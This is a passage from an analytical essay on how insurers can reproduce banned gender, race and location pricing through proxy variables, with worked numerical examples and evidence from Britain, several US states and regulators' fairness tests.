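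Most people have some typically male and some typically female characteristics, so the average gap returns more slowly. One variable of this kind restores £100 of the £400 difference between men's and women's average prices, two restore £160, and three restore £207. Some British insurers were using more than 400 rating factors when the Financial Conduct Authority studied them.

Gender can also affect prices through an insurer's advertising, even when the insurer doesn't use advertising to calculate individual prices. An insurer that advertises mainly to young women might attract a customer base that is 80 percent female. Its average cost would then be £680, so it could charge everyone £680, while a rival with equal numbers of men and women charged £800. The Commission's guidelines allow this. Men can buy the cheaper policy too, but the insurer can keep its price lower only as long as few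 of them do.

### When the factor also measures risk

Occupation in this example would fail the Commission's test, because it has no effect on risk except through gender. Engine size is harder to judge. Oxera's *Gender and insurance* gives an example with 100 men and 100 women, in which 70 of the men drive 3-litre cars and 70 of the women drive 1-litre cars. Insurance costs twice as much for the larger engine as for the smaller one, and twice as much for men as for women.

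If a woman with the smaller engine pays £300 before the ban, a woman with the larger engine and a man with the smaller one each pay £600, and a man with the larger engine pays £1,200. Once the insurer drops gender and charges drivers the average cost for their engine size, the prices become £390 and £1,020. The larger engine now costs about 2.6 times as much to insure, although the engine itself only doubles the risk. The rest of the difference arises because drivers with the larger engine are more likely to be men.

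The insurer could have kept the engine factor at two and still collected the same total by charging £470 and £940. This makes it possible to split the remaining gap between men and women into two parts:

| Pricing method | Average woman pays | Average man pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gender | £390 | £1,020 | £630 |
| Without gender, engine factor held at 2 | £611 | £799 | £188 |
| Without gender, engine factor free to adjust | £579 | £831 | £252 |

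Of the £252 gap that remains after the ban, £188 reflects the real risk of larger engines and £64 is a proxy effect. The Commission's test doesn't separate the two. Engine size is clearly a true risk factor, so the insurer may use it, but the guidelines set no limit on how much it may affect the premium. The same problem arises in ratebook optimization.

The averages also don't show what happens to unusual customers. The woman with the larger car sees her premium rise from £600 to £1,020, because the insurer now treats her as probably a man. The man with the smaller car pays £390 instead of £600. Despite a ban meant to stop insurers from judging people by their sex, they can still charge each customer according to the usual sex of people who drive similar cars.

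In *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?* (2015), Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler used a car insurer's records to study proxy effects. They compared the usual industry approach of omitting gender with a benchmark in which other variables did not adjust to stand in for gender. They concluded that proxy effects would probably influence premiums for younger and older drivers. Actuaries have developed formulas that remove these effects.

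*Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) found that leaving gender out of its models only slightly weakened the relationship between gender and price. One reason was that men and women differed in how often their policies had a second driver. The study measured the whole remaining relationship, including any part that reflects real differences in risk, so its result does not isolate proxy effects.

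### Forecasts and the first year in Britain

From December 21, 2012, an amendment to the Equality Act barred British insurers from pricing new contracts by gender. Forecasters mostly agreed that young women would pay more for car insurance. Before the judgment, Oxera's *The use of gender in insurance pricing*, which drew on a report for the Association of British Insurers, estimated that their premiums would rise by up to 25 percent on average. A study for German insurers forecast an 11 percent rise across Europe, according to Insurance Post's *Young women could see 11% rise in car premiums*. As the ban approached, InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance* reported a warning from the AA, a motoring organization, that the youngest women would often pay up to 30 percent more.

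The first month looked worse than any of these forecasts. *One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013), by the British comparison site Uswitch, reported that premiums for women aged 17 and 18 had risen 50 percent, while men's had fallen by up to 12 percent. The overall gap between men's and women's premiums shrank from 14 percent to 2 percent.

Figures for the first full year look quite different. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) cites an analysis by the comparison site GoCompare of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Women aged 17 to 20 paid £9 more than before, but women as a whole paid £59 less. Premiums for men and women together fell by £146. If this is an average across all drivers, men's premiums must have fallen by more, so the gap between men's and women's premiums still narrowed.

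Two things probably account for much of the disagreement. Uswitch reported on the first month, when insurers had little experience of pricing without gender, and its steepest rise was for drivers aged 17 and 18, not 17 to 20. Premiums were also falling for other reasons, such as a change in the law in April 2013 that reduced the cost of personal injury claims. This makes the forecasts hard to judge. If a young woman's premium rose by £9 but would otherwise have fallen with the rest, the ban may have cost her a good deal more than £9.

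In April 2016 Michael Gove, then Britain's justice secretary, said the European Court had increased the price of insurance for women. Gil-Bazo correctly replied that the Court had ordered equal treatment and left the price to insurers, who could have complied by charging men less. But here again, the GoCompare figures can't show whether women paid more than they would have without the ruling.

On the day the ban took effect, New Statesman's *Gender-neutral pricing won't work the way you think* (2012) suggested that competition might bring premiums down to a level between the old male and female prices. That seems to be roughly what happened for a while.

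### The gap opens again

The gap later widened. Between January 2018 and January 2020, men's average premium was £581 and women's was £460, according to MoneySuperMarket figures in PassMeFast's *Gender gap car insurance*. The £121 difference was 26 percent of the women's premium, compared with the 14 percent that Uswitch had reported before the ban.

More recent evidence supports this. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, the head of the comparison site Quotezone agreed that customers with the title "Mr" often get higher quotes, but he attributed this to differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions, not to title or gender. The article also includes the claim that men are twice as likely as women to have more severe driving convictions.

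Some people concluded that the ban had backfired. PassMeFast, a driving school company, wrote that it "ended up widening" the gap. The comparison is weak because the 14 percent and the later figures come from different sets of customers, and the later averages don't adjust for age, car or mileage. Still, a gap of around a quarter several years into the ban shows that removing gender from the calculation did not equalize what men and women paid.

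### Evidence from occupation

The best-known evidence that British insurers replaced gender with a proxy comes from Stephen McDonald, who presented his results to the Royal Economic Society in April 2015. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) summarizes his finding that dental nurses, most of whom are women, paid 10 percent less than the average premium, while civil engineers, most of whom are men, paid 13 percent more. The pattern appeared among young drivers but not older ones.

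These differences are smaller than occupation could produce if it served purely as a proxy for gender. At The Times' prices of £1,500 and £2,300, an occupation that was 95 percent women would pay about 19 percent less than the average of the two. But that calculation assumes the insurer has no other information suggesting a customer's gender. If her car and mileage already suggest that she is a woman, her occupation would affect her price less.

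Figures from the AA suggested that insurers were giving occupation and other factors more weight now that they couldn't use gender. Fitch, a credit rating agency, rejected the idea that occupation was standing in for gender. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, a response to the AA figures, sets out Fitch's argument that a person's job reveals something about their driving habits and lifestyle, and that insurers had used it long before the ban. Fitch also cited a 2011 survey by the comparison site Confused.com that predated the ruling.

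Fitch's point about timing matters because if dental nurses already paid 10 percent less than average in 2011, the difference in 2015 would be no evidence that insurers had adapted to the ban. An increase in the difference would be much stronger evidence. But insurers' use of occupation before the ban doesn't show that its effect on prices stayed the same. In Oxera's example, insurers had always charged more for large engines, and the ban still raised the engine factor from 2 to 2.6.

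The age pattern is harder for Fitch to explain. Young men and women differ greatly in what they cost to insure, so an occupation that reveals gender is useful for pricing young drivers. This difference usually shrinks with age, making the proxy less useful. If dental nurses were simply more careful drivers, at least some of the discount would probably remain at 50. The job may affect driving only among the young, perhaps through commuting, but its use as a proxy for gender seems a more likely explanation for at least part of the pattern.

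### Why the gap might have widened

A proxy effect alone can't easily make the gap wider than it was before the ban. In Oxera's example, the gap fell from £630 to £252 even with the proxy. Adding more variables would move it back toward £630, but not past it if costs stayed the same and insurers had already priced gender accurately. Even variables that identified every customer's gender perfectly would only return insurers to the prices they charged before the ban.

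A second explanation is that the ban made insurers measure risk better. The blogger backofmind, in *Sheilas' wheels within Sheilas' wheels*, argues that gender had been an easy way to select customers, and that without it insurers paid more attention to mileage, claims, convictions and types of occupation. On this account, the gap grew because the old prices had not reflected how much riskier men were. Insurers can also fit driving monitors, which record data such as speed and braking. These let a young man prove that he drives carefully, which he couldn't do when the insurer relied on his sex.

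The blogger's explanation is by far the most favorable to the ban, because it would mean the rule had achieved what Kokott wanted by making insurers look at conduct instead of using sex as a substitute for it. But better measurement would not by itself widen the average gap between men's and women's premiums. If insurers had been charging men as a group what men cost, measuring mileage would raise premiums for men who drive a lot and lower them for men who drive little, leaving the male average unchanged. The explanation works only if insurers had undercharged men relative to women for years, despite having the claims data to notice. That is possible, since insurers often depart from their indicated prices, but the blogger would need evidence that it happened.

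The third possibility is a change in who buys insurance and what they insure. Suppose a comparison site's male customers are 80 older men who pay £400 and 20 young men who pay £1,000, an average of £520. If cheaper premiums bring in 20 more young men who also pay £1,000, the male average rises to £600, although no individual pays more. A young woman facing a higher premium might choose a smaller car or become a named driver on a parent's policy, and either choice could remove an expensive quote from the female average.

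The published average premiums of £581 for men and £460 for women are consistent with insurers inferring gender from dozens of variables, but also with men driving further, having more convictions and choosing more expensive cars. An analyst could tell these explanations apart only with individual records of gender, rating factors, premiums and claims from before and after the ban. Even then, mileage would be partly a measure of risk and partly a clue to gender, as engine size is in Oxera's example.

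Testing whether insurers use gender directly is simpler than testing whether they use proxies for it. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) describes an audit of Italian car insurance in which researchers requested pairs of quotes that differed only in the driver's gender. In 89 percent of pairs, the top quotes were within €5 of each other, and the median difference was zero. This is good evidence that Italian insurers mostly obey the ban on using gender directly. The audit can't detect proxies, because the man and woman in each pair have the same car, address and occupation. A supervisor who relied on this test alone would find nothing wrong with the insurer that charges £620 in one occupation and £992 in another.

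### Health, life insurance and annuities

Smoking status can act as a proxy for gender in health and life insurance, as occupation does in car insurance. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) tested this on simulated customers whose gender and smoking status were correlated. The model that used gender closely matched each group's true expected costs. When the researchers removed gender, premiums still discriminated indirectly, because smoking status partly indicated gender. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the true costs and could be sure what caused the discrimination, which isn't possible with the British averages. But a simulation can't show how large the effect is among real customers.

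Smoking would easily pass the Commission's test because it damages health regardless of sex. An insurer could therefore defend using it to set premiums and still charge smokers too much or too little, because part of the premium actually reflects gender.

Annuities reverse the usual positions of men and women. An annuity pays a retired person an income for life in return for a lump sum, so women, who tend to live longer, cost the insurer more. Ignoring interest and expenses, suppose men live for 20 years after buying an annuity and women for 24. £100,000 would then buy a man £5,000 a year and a woman £4,167. If equal numbers of men and women buy annuities, the insurer can afford to pay everyone £4,545 a year.

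A man may think this is a bad deal and keep his savings. If half the men do so, the insurer can afford to pay each remaining customer only £4,412. Drivers can opt out less easily, because they need insurance to use a car. An annuity provider also fixes the income at the start, so it can't adjust the price after watching a customer's behavior for a few months, as a car insurer can with a driving monitor.

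Since December 2012, insurers have had to offer men and women the same rates on new annuities bought with personal savings, although the blogger who welcomed the ban's effects on car insurance thought this "simply isn't possible". The Commission's guidelines place annuities from an employer's pension scheme under a separate directive, which still allows different benefits for men and women when actuarial calculations justify them.

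## Banned personal factors in Montana, California and Michigan

Montana banned gender pricing in every kind of insurance decades before the European Union did. Women's groups won the law in 1983, according to Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz's *Litigating Sex-Based Discrimination in Insurance*, and it took effect in 1985. Six more states, including California in 2019, later banned the practice, but only in car insurance. From July 2020, Michigan barred car insurers from using seven personal factors, including gender, occupation and ZIP code. Less than a year later, Montana repealed its law.

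### Montana's repeal

The insurance industry argued for years that Montana's ban raised some premiums and left customers with less choice. When a state Senate panel considered repeal in 2009, defenders of the ban said it was unfair to set different rates by gender, Insurance Journal reported. Claims Journal's *Montana Panel Considers Ending Unisex Rates* (2013) describes a later repeal attempt, when a 20-year-old with no accidents or tickets testified that he would pay more "simply because I am a male". Kokott had made a similar objection in Europe. But if young men as a group cost more to insure, young women help pay for the lower premium he wanted to keep.

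The repeal passed in 2021. The Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 379* (2021) declares that pricing from actuarial tables based on sex or marital status is nondiscriminatory, restoring the usual American view that a price difference is fair if it reflects cost. The state's insurance commissioner, Troy Downing, said in *House Bill 379* (2021) that the old law had "artificially inflated" women's premiums, particularly for life and car insurance. Some of the research he cited came from the Montana chapter of NAIFA, an association of insurance agents that had helped write the bill.

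The Consumer Federation of America predicted the opposite, that women would pay more for car insurance. In May 2022, after the repeal took effect, the federation (2022) published quotes for minimum cover from four major insurers. Two charged women more, one charged men more and one charged both the same, with gaps of up to $230 a year between otherwise identical drivers. Women probably lost from the repeal at the two insurers that charged them more, since they would previously have paid the same as men.

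These quotes count against the claim that the ban raised women's car premiums across the board. But they cover only four insurers, don't compare premiums before and after the repeal, and leave out life insurance, where women had the most to gain. Neither side tested whether insurers used proxies for gender during the 36 years of the ban.

### California's frozen factors

California already restricted rating factors more tightly than most states. Under Proposition 103, a 1988 ballot measure, a car insurer must give the most weight to a customer's driving record, then to annual mileage, then to years of driving experience. The insurer may add other factors only from a list approved by the insurance commissioner. Gender was on that list until January 2019.

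The California Department of Insurance's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018) argued that gender no longer seemed substantially related to risk. Some companies found women riskier and others found similar men riskier, and the effect varied by location. The commissioner, Dave Jones, told Stateline (2019) that insurers were "all over the map" on gender. The department added that men and women did not differ in accidents caused by distracted driving, and that insurers had no claims data for pricing drivers with the new "nonbinary" licenses. It also preferred factors that drivers can control.

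Insurers may have disagreed because gender is a poor guide to risk, or because they differed in what else they measured. If men drive more, an insurer with accurate mileage records will attribute their extra claims to mileage and find little effect of gender, while an insurer with poor records will find men riskier. Either way, the department's case differed from the European Court's, which did not depend on whether gender predicted claims. An industry group called gender a "legitimate rating factor", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Gender Inequality In California Auto Insurance Rates Will No Longer Be Allowed*. The rule left marital status on the approved list.

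California also controlled how insurers removed gender. By July 1, 2019, each insurer that used gender in its rating plan had to file a new plan that dropped it but otherwise matched the last approved one. If the old plan combined gender with another factor, such as driving experience, the insurer had to separate the two and remove gender. All other relativities had to stay the same, but the insurer could change its base rate to keep total premiums the same.

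Other factors could not grow to stand in for gender, at least at first, as in the version of Oxera's example that holds the engine factor at 2. The department chose this method mainly to get the rule working quickly and at the same time for every company, but it is also the most direct safeguard against proxies in any of the three states. The safeguard lasts only until an insurer files its next ordinary plan, when the insurer can re-estimate its other factors. Each optional factor must still weigh less than driving experience, which limits how much of gender's effect these factors can then absorb.

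The department used the rating plans of 17 insurers, with 64 percent of the market, to forecast the effects, assuming that each would charge everyone the average of its male and female relativities. Women with up to three years' driving experience would pay 6.0 percent more, or $59 a year, and men with the same experience would pay $59 less. After nine years of driving, women would save $7 and men would pay $7 more. Since about 86 percent of drivers had that much experience, the average change for each sex would be only $1.

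These figures are forecasts, not measured premiums. The department also said it lacked the data to assess indirect effects through other factors, such as location. California's rule therefore leaves insurers some room to substitute other factors for gender, but this evidence doesn't establish whether they did. California insurers had less reason to look for a proxy than British insurers. The forecast implies that new male drivers had been paying about 12 percent more than new female drivers, while the British quotes in The Times differed by more than 50 percent.

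### What Michigan banned and what it left

Michigan had the most expensive car insurance in the country when it rewrote its law in 2019. The biggest change was to let drivers buy less medical cover. The reform also added a list of forbidden factors to the Michigan Legislature's *The Insurance Code of 1956*: sex, marital status, home ownership, educational level, occupation, credit score and "the postal zone in which the insured resides". The next subsection still lets insurers group car insurance risks "by territory". Insurers can't use ZIP codes, but they can divide the state into areas of any other shape or size.

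The ban on credit scores was even narrower. In its chapter on credit, the Michigan Legislature defined a credit score as a number from 300 to 850 that measures credit risk. It separately defined an insurance score as the output of a model that uses credit information to predict insurance losses. Insurers that meet certain conditions may still use insurance scores. Both scores can draw on the same history of debts and payments.

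The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) examined the state's seven largest car insurers and found that none had been using credit scores before the ban, only insurance scores, so they didn't need a substitute. The information the law still permits has a large effect on premiums. In a Consumer Federation of America study cited by The Markup (2024), safe drivers in Michigan with poor credit paid 263 percent more on average than otherwise identical drivers with good credit.

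Like California, Michigan has a list of permitted factors, but its code lets insurers add others that reflect expected losses or expenses. Some of the plans The Markup examined had around 75. The code addresses proxies in one place, where it lets insurers count the licensed drivers in a household, but not as "an indirect measure of marital status". It has no similar clause for ZIP codes.

Michigan lawmakers had proposed stricter limits. During the debate in May 2019, state representative Isaac Robinson tried unsuccessfully to ban territorial pricing for some types of cover. MichiganVotes' *2019 House Bill 4397 / Public Act 22* (2019) records another of his amendments, which would have covered credit information as well as credit scores. A separate bill would also have barred any measure of a customer's price elasticity. None of these proposals became law. Amanda Nothaft, a researcher at the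 University of Michigan, told The Markup that she blamed the legislature's leaders for the result, not the insurers.

### From ZIP codes to grid squares

To compare the insurers' new maps, The Markup isolated the part of each premium that depends on a customer's address. It then ranked each insurer's areas by price and worked out who lived in the most expensive fifth.

| Insurer | Areas before the ban | Areas after the ban | Share of Black residents in the most expensive fifth | Share of White residents |
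|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | ZIP codes | 78,015 grid squares | 69% | 28% |
| State Farm | ZIP codes | About 176,700 grid squares | 62% | Under 10% |
| Liberty Mutual | ZIP codes | 83 counties | 76% | 41% |
| Auto Club | Counties | Census tracts | 58% | 7% |
| Citizens | Census block groups | Census block groups | 57% | 7% |

The other two insurers, Auto-Owners and Progressive, replaced ZIP codes with custom maps that The Markup couldn't match to census data.

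Allstate provides the clearest evidence of substitution. It told regulators that it had calculated the new grid rates by averaging the old ZIP code rates, weighted by land area, to avoid large changes for customers. A grid square with 70 percent of its land in a ZIP code with a $1,000 base rate and the rest in one with a $600 base rate would get a rate of 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $600 = $880. A square entirely within the first ZIP code would keep the $1,000 rate. There are about 80 squares for each of Michigan's nearly one thousand ZIP codes, so the squares reproduce most of the old map.

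The Markup found that 84 percent of the borders across which Allstate's rates rose by at least 10 percent followed the Census Bureau's approximations of ZIP codes, which fits this account. Allstate had an ordinary reason for carrying over the values of the factor that Michigan had banned. California required insurers to keep most of their old factors for a similar purpose, but those factors were still legal.

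Among the other insurers, Liberty Mutual moved to much larger areas, which prevented it from charging different rates to neighborhoods in the same county, while State Farm moved to much smaller ones. Critics said the law had pushed insurers toward more precise targeting, but the two companies whose prices followed race most closely, Auto Club and Citizens, had not been using ZIP codes. Citizens kept its old areas, and Auto Club stopped using counties, which the law still allowed, so the ban can't easily explain the racial pattern in either company's prices.

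### Race, neighborhoods and claims costs

Detroit's northern boundary, 8 Mile Road, separates some of the highest prices from much lower ones. On average, State Farm's charge for location was about 40 percent higher just south of the road than just north of it. The areas to the south were 88 percent Black, compared with 50 percent to the north. In a test, an insurance agent changed one Detroit woman's address to a mostly White suburb 13 miles away, and her quote fell from about $3,500 a year to less than $1,800.

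For Allstate and Liberty Mutual, The Markup could compare prices before and after the reform. At each company, the share of Black residents living in the most expensive fifth of areas rose by two percentage points, to the levels in the table. This is weak evidence that the reform made things worse for Black residents. The share of White residents living in those areas rose by more, from 19 to 28 percent at Allstate and from 26 to 41 percent at Liberty Mutual, so the racial gap narrowed. Both companies had also redrawn their areas, so the most expensive fifth contained more of the state's population. At Liberty Mutual, it held half of all residents, up from about a third.

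Insurers and the state's regulator objected that The Markup had ignored claims costs, pointing to denser traffic, more litigation and higher repair bills in cities. The Markup tested part of this argument and found that in Auto Club's most densely populated areas, over 70 percent of Black residents lived in the places with the highest charges, compared with about 25 percent of White residents. Density alone therefore can't explain the difference. Leaving out coverage for theft and break-ins also made little difference to the racial pattern.

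But the objection is still reasonable, because two equally dense neighborhoods can have very different claims. A study in Washington, D.C., found that Black drivers paid more and also cost insurers more in claims, although the city bans pricing by location altogether. In four other states, however, a 2017 investigation by the news organization ProPublica found that many of the premium differences between White and minority neighborhoods were wider than risk could explain. The Michigan analysis shows that location still raises premiums in Black neighborhoods, but not how much of the increase reflects claims.

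### Who paid less in Michigan

Early figures suggest that the ban on personal factors did little for Detroit. Rosanes, in *Report finds Michigan auto insurance rates remain high despite reform law*, reports that the average premium in Michigan fell from $3,106 in 2019 to $2,535 after the reform began, while Detroit's fell from $6,314 to $5,146. Both dropped by about 18 percent, so Detroit drivers still paid about twice the state average. If insurers had stopped charging for location and credit, Detroit's premiums should have fallen by more. Nothaft and Cooney, in *Building on Michigan's Auto Insurance Reform Law*, concluded that insurers had replaced the banned factors with proxies, and recommended that Michigan adopt California's system of required factors with fixed priorities. Their conclusion fits Allstate's map but not insurance scores, which companies kept using as before.

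Most of the savings came from the change in medical cover. *The Impact of Michigan Auto Insurance Reform* (Krafcheck, Pipkorn and Pettit, 2025), a study commissioned by the state, estimated that by 2024 the average premium was $357 per vehicle lower than it would have been without the reform. Premiums for injury cover fell by $369, and those for liability cover rose slightly. Actual premiums rose by close to $200 between 2019 and 2024 because other increases outweighed the savings, as Michigan Public reported in *Michigan officials insist 2019 auto no-fault law lowered car insurance rates* (2025).

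The study also found that the reform affected single male and female policyholders similarly. That is consistent with California's forecast that removing gender would have an average effect close to zero, but an average across all ages would hide a change for young drivers. Some customers lost an advantage under the reform. Before it, according to Bridge Michigan, Progressive charged 20-year-old women less than men of the same age, and Auto Club gave college graduates a discount of 9 or 10 percent.

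Five of the seven insurers still used education in pricing by offering discounts to young full-time students with high grades, which the law allows. The law doesn't cover motorcycle insurance, and four of the seven still used the banned factors there. The Markup concluded that insurers could get around every ban in some way. For sex and marital status, that conclusion is based on motorcycle policies, so it doesn't show that insurers replaced either factor in car insurance.

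Michigan's Senate approved an explicit ban on price optimization in July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Bill to ban basing insurance rates on consumer behavior heads to state House* (2026). A month earlier, a Senate committee had backed a bill to make insurers cut car premiums by at least 10 percent, according to Cueto's *Insurance group urges Michigan Senate to reject auto rate bill* (2026). If each insurer cut all its customers' premiums by the same percentage, Detroit drivers would still pay about twice the state average.

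## Testing insurers' models for proxies in Colorado and New York

Michigan's legislature banned a list of factors, and insurers kept much of the same information by using variables not on the list. Colorado decided in 2021 to instead let insurers use credit scores, occupation and many other kinds of data, but require them to check whether the results unfairly discriminate. New York's insurance regulator set out similar expectations in 2024. Both states rely on statistical tests, which can give opposite results depending on what they measure and how insurers determine their customers' race.

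### Colorado's law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. It mainly targets external consumer data, which insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting. This data includes credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership, education and occupation. The law covers marketing and claims handling as well as pricing.

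Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses external data that correlate with a protected characteristic and that lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

The condition about losses seems to allow proxies that predict claims accurately. In the earlier example, an insurer charged £620 in a mostly female occupation and £992 in a mostly male one, only because women cost £600 and men £1,000. Occupation is external data in Colorado, it correlates with sex, and men pay more. But men also cost more, so the insurer could argue that the difference in premiums doesn't exceed the difference in losses. A surcharge based on a demand model would be harder to defend, because a customer's reluctance to leave doesn't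 add to the insurer's losses.

The law also exempts documents that insurers give the commissioner from public records requests and subpoenas, and bars their use in private lawsuits. Without the insurer's consent, the commissioner may publish only aggregated or anonymized data. These rules would make it much harder for outsiders to check an insurer's tests in Colorado, since most of what the public knows about Allstate's pricing came from a public rate filing and a private lawsuit.

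### Colorado's missing test

Colorado's insurance regulator first wrote rules on how insurers manage their models. These rules took effect for life insurers in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them to private car insurance and health benefit plans from October 15, 2025. For car insurers, external data include recordings from driving monitors.

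An insurer that uses external data must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, explain what each is for, and have its board or a board committee oversee them. It remains responsible for models it buys from other companies. Each year, an officer must sign a report confirming that the insurer complies. If it doesn't, the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem. The law protects many groups, but these rules only require insurers to look for racial discrimination.

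The rules also require insurers to describe the statistical tests they have run, using standards set by the regulator, but the regulator has not yet adopted those standards. In June 2026, three weeks before the first full reports from car and health insurers were due, it reissued a bulletin that excuses insurers from describing any tests until it adopts them, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after the law passed, Colorado insurers had to document their models but did not have to report whether the models had passed a test.

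In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a test for life insurers in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. An insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address. It would then check whether Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants were approved less often or charged more than White applicants, after allowing for the type and size of the policy, age, gender and tobacco use. If a difference was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points for approvals or 5 percent of the average premium rate, the insurer would have to find out which external variables contributed to it.

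Insurers wanted more freedom over which factors the test controls for. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes an alternative that the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed in June 2024. It would control for the output of the insurer's own model and look only for racial differences that remained. This would make the test very weak. If the premium follows directly from the model's output, customers with the same output pay the same premium, so almost no racial difference would remain, however strongly the model depends on race.

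### What New York expects

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. It covers underwriting and pricing by every insurer authorized in the state, so from the start it applied more widely than Colorado's rules.

Law firms differ on what the New York letter requires insurers to show about proxies. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (2024) told clients that they should demonstrate that external data do not serve as an unlawful proxy for a protected class. But Mayer Brown (2024) said the department had changed this point, and that the final letter did not affirmatively require insurers to demonstrate this. On that reading, an insurer has to look for proxies but does not have to prove there are none.

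An insurer that finds a correlation should next consider whether using the data is a legitimate business necessity, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Insurers in the Crosshairs Part II*. Like the European Commission's test for true risk factors, this test doesn't limit how much weight the insurer gives the variable.

The department also encourages insurers to measure whether their prices have disproportionate effects on protected groups, but it lets them choose the method. Its January 2024 proposal listed several measures, such as the ratio between two groups' outcomes. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) points out that the proposal did not settle whether insurers should adjust for differences in risk before comparing groups. This choice can determine the result, so an insurer can pick a test it expects to pass.

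European rules are also more specific about procedures than about results. The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance as high-risk, and requires companies to examine their data for bias, document the systems and keep them under human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The high-risk category does not include car or home insurance pricing. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI explains how existing insurance law applies to systems outside that category. EIOPA expects insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove bias, in proportion to the risk, but sets no limit like the 5 percent in Colorado's draft.

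### The coefficient-shift test

Colorado's draft would have used a coefficient-shift test to identify proxies. The analyst fits a regression without the protected characteristic, then adds it and checks whether the effects of the other variables change. If a variable's effect shrinks, that variable had been carrying some of the information in the protected characteristic.

Suppose an analyst uses the test on claims in the occupation example. When the model leaves out gender, customers in the mostly male occupation appear to cost £372 more than those in the mostly female one. Once the analyst adds gender, the model attributes £400 to being a man and nothing to occupation, so occupation was purely a proxy for gender.

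The test can also measure a partial proxy. In the example with large and small engines, adding gender to the model lowers the engine factor from about 2.6 to 2, so the insurer could correct the factor without dropping it. According to Huang and Hooker, the US Federal Trade Commission used the same approach in 2007 to study whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race in models of car insurance claims.

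The Colorado draft has a serious flaw because it applies the test to the insurer's premiums instead of its claims. In the occupation example, the premium is exactly £620, plus £372 for anyone in the mostly male occupation. A man and a woman in the same job pay the same price, so adding gender to a model of premiums leaves the effect of occupation at £372, and the test finds no proxy. The insurer would fail the draft's first stage, which compares the groups' premiums, and then could not identify the variable responsible.

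The draft test can also lead to the opposite mistake. Insurers usually multiply their rating factors together, but under the draft they would model premiums by adding up the effects. This simpler model won't reproduce the premiums exactly, and adding race may shift some of its coefficients only because race helps to account for the model's errors. The Colorado Division of Insurance proposed to treat any difference in an external variable's coefficient, however small, as unfair discrimination that the insurer must correct. Almost every coefficient would probably shift by at least a fraction of a cent.

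Testing claims would avoid these problems, but life insurers may wait decades to learn what a policy costs them, which may be why the draft used premiums. Car insurers, by contrast, have claims data within a year or so. If Colorado writes a test for car insurance, it would do better to compare each factor's effect on premiums with its effect on claims in a model that includes race.

### The discrimination-free price

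Suppose the test finds a proxy. Dropping the variable is the simplest remedy, but it wastes information when the variable also measures risk, as engine size does. Actuaries have developed a more precise correction, known as the discrimination-free price. The insurer first fits a claims model that includes gender, so that other variables have no reason to stand in for it. It then predicts what each customer would cost as a man and as a woman, and averages the two predictions:

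price(x) = w × cost(man, x) + (1 − w) × cost(woman, x).

Here x is everything the insurer may use, and w is a fixed weight, such as the share of men among all its customers. The "unawareness" price has the same form, but its weight changes with x. With a fixed weight, a customer's occupation can affect the price only if it changes the expected cost of insuring a man or a woman.

In the occupation example, with a weight of one half, everyone pays £800. This removes the proxy effect, but customers in the mostly female occupation now pay £180 more than their average cost, and those in the mostly male one pay £192 less. Rivals that kept using occupation could undercut the insurer, so it is unlikely to adopt this method unless a rule makes its rivals adopt it too.

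Total premiums may not match total claims either. If the insurer has 100 customers in each of the two occupations, 103 of the 200 are men and total claims are £161,200. Charging everyone £800 brings in only £160,000. Weighting by the actual share of men raises the price to £806, which covers the claims.

In the engine example, prices based on the correct share of men are still too low to cover claims. Half the customers are men, so the formula gives £450 for a small engine and £900 for a large one. These prices average £675 per customer, but claims average £705. The formula uses 50 percent as the share of men among drivers with large engines, but the actual share is 70 percent, and being a man adds most to the cost in that group. The insurer can raise both prices by the same percentage, to £470 and £940. It would charge the same prices if it held the engine factor at 2.

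Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, define freedom from discrimination differently. They also let the insurer use protected data in its claims model, but then look for the smallest change to the model's probabilities that stops the price from responding to small changes in the protected characteristic. To avoid making some customers subsidize others, they require expected losses to stay the same for customers with the same permitted characteristics. In the occupation example, this condition would seem to keep the expected losses at £620 and £992, preserving the difference that the discrimination-free price removes.

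### Why the criteria conflict

A regulator could ask for prices with no proxy effect, equal average prices, or prices that match each group's costs equally well. An insurer generally can't satisfy all three at once. If men cost more to insure than women on average, prices that match each group's costs must be higher for men on average. Equal average prices would then overcharge women or undercharge men. These two standards are compatible only if both groups have the same average cost.

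The engine example shows how the conflict works in practice:

| Pricing method | Small engine | Large engine | Men's average price minus women's | Women's average price minus their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | £300 for women, £600 for men | £600 for women, £1,200 for men | £630 | £0 |
| Leaves out gender | £390 | £1,020 | £252 | £189 |
| Discrimination-free, raised to cover claims | £470 | £940 | £188 | £221 |
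| One price for everyone | £705 | £705 | £0 | £315 |

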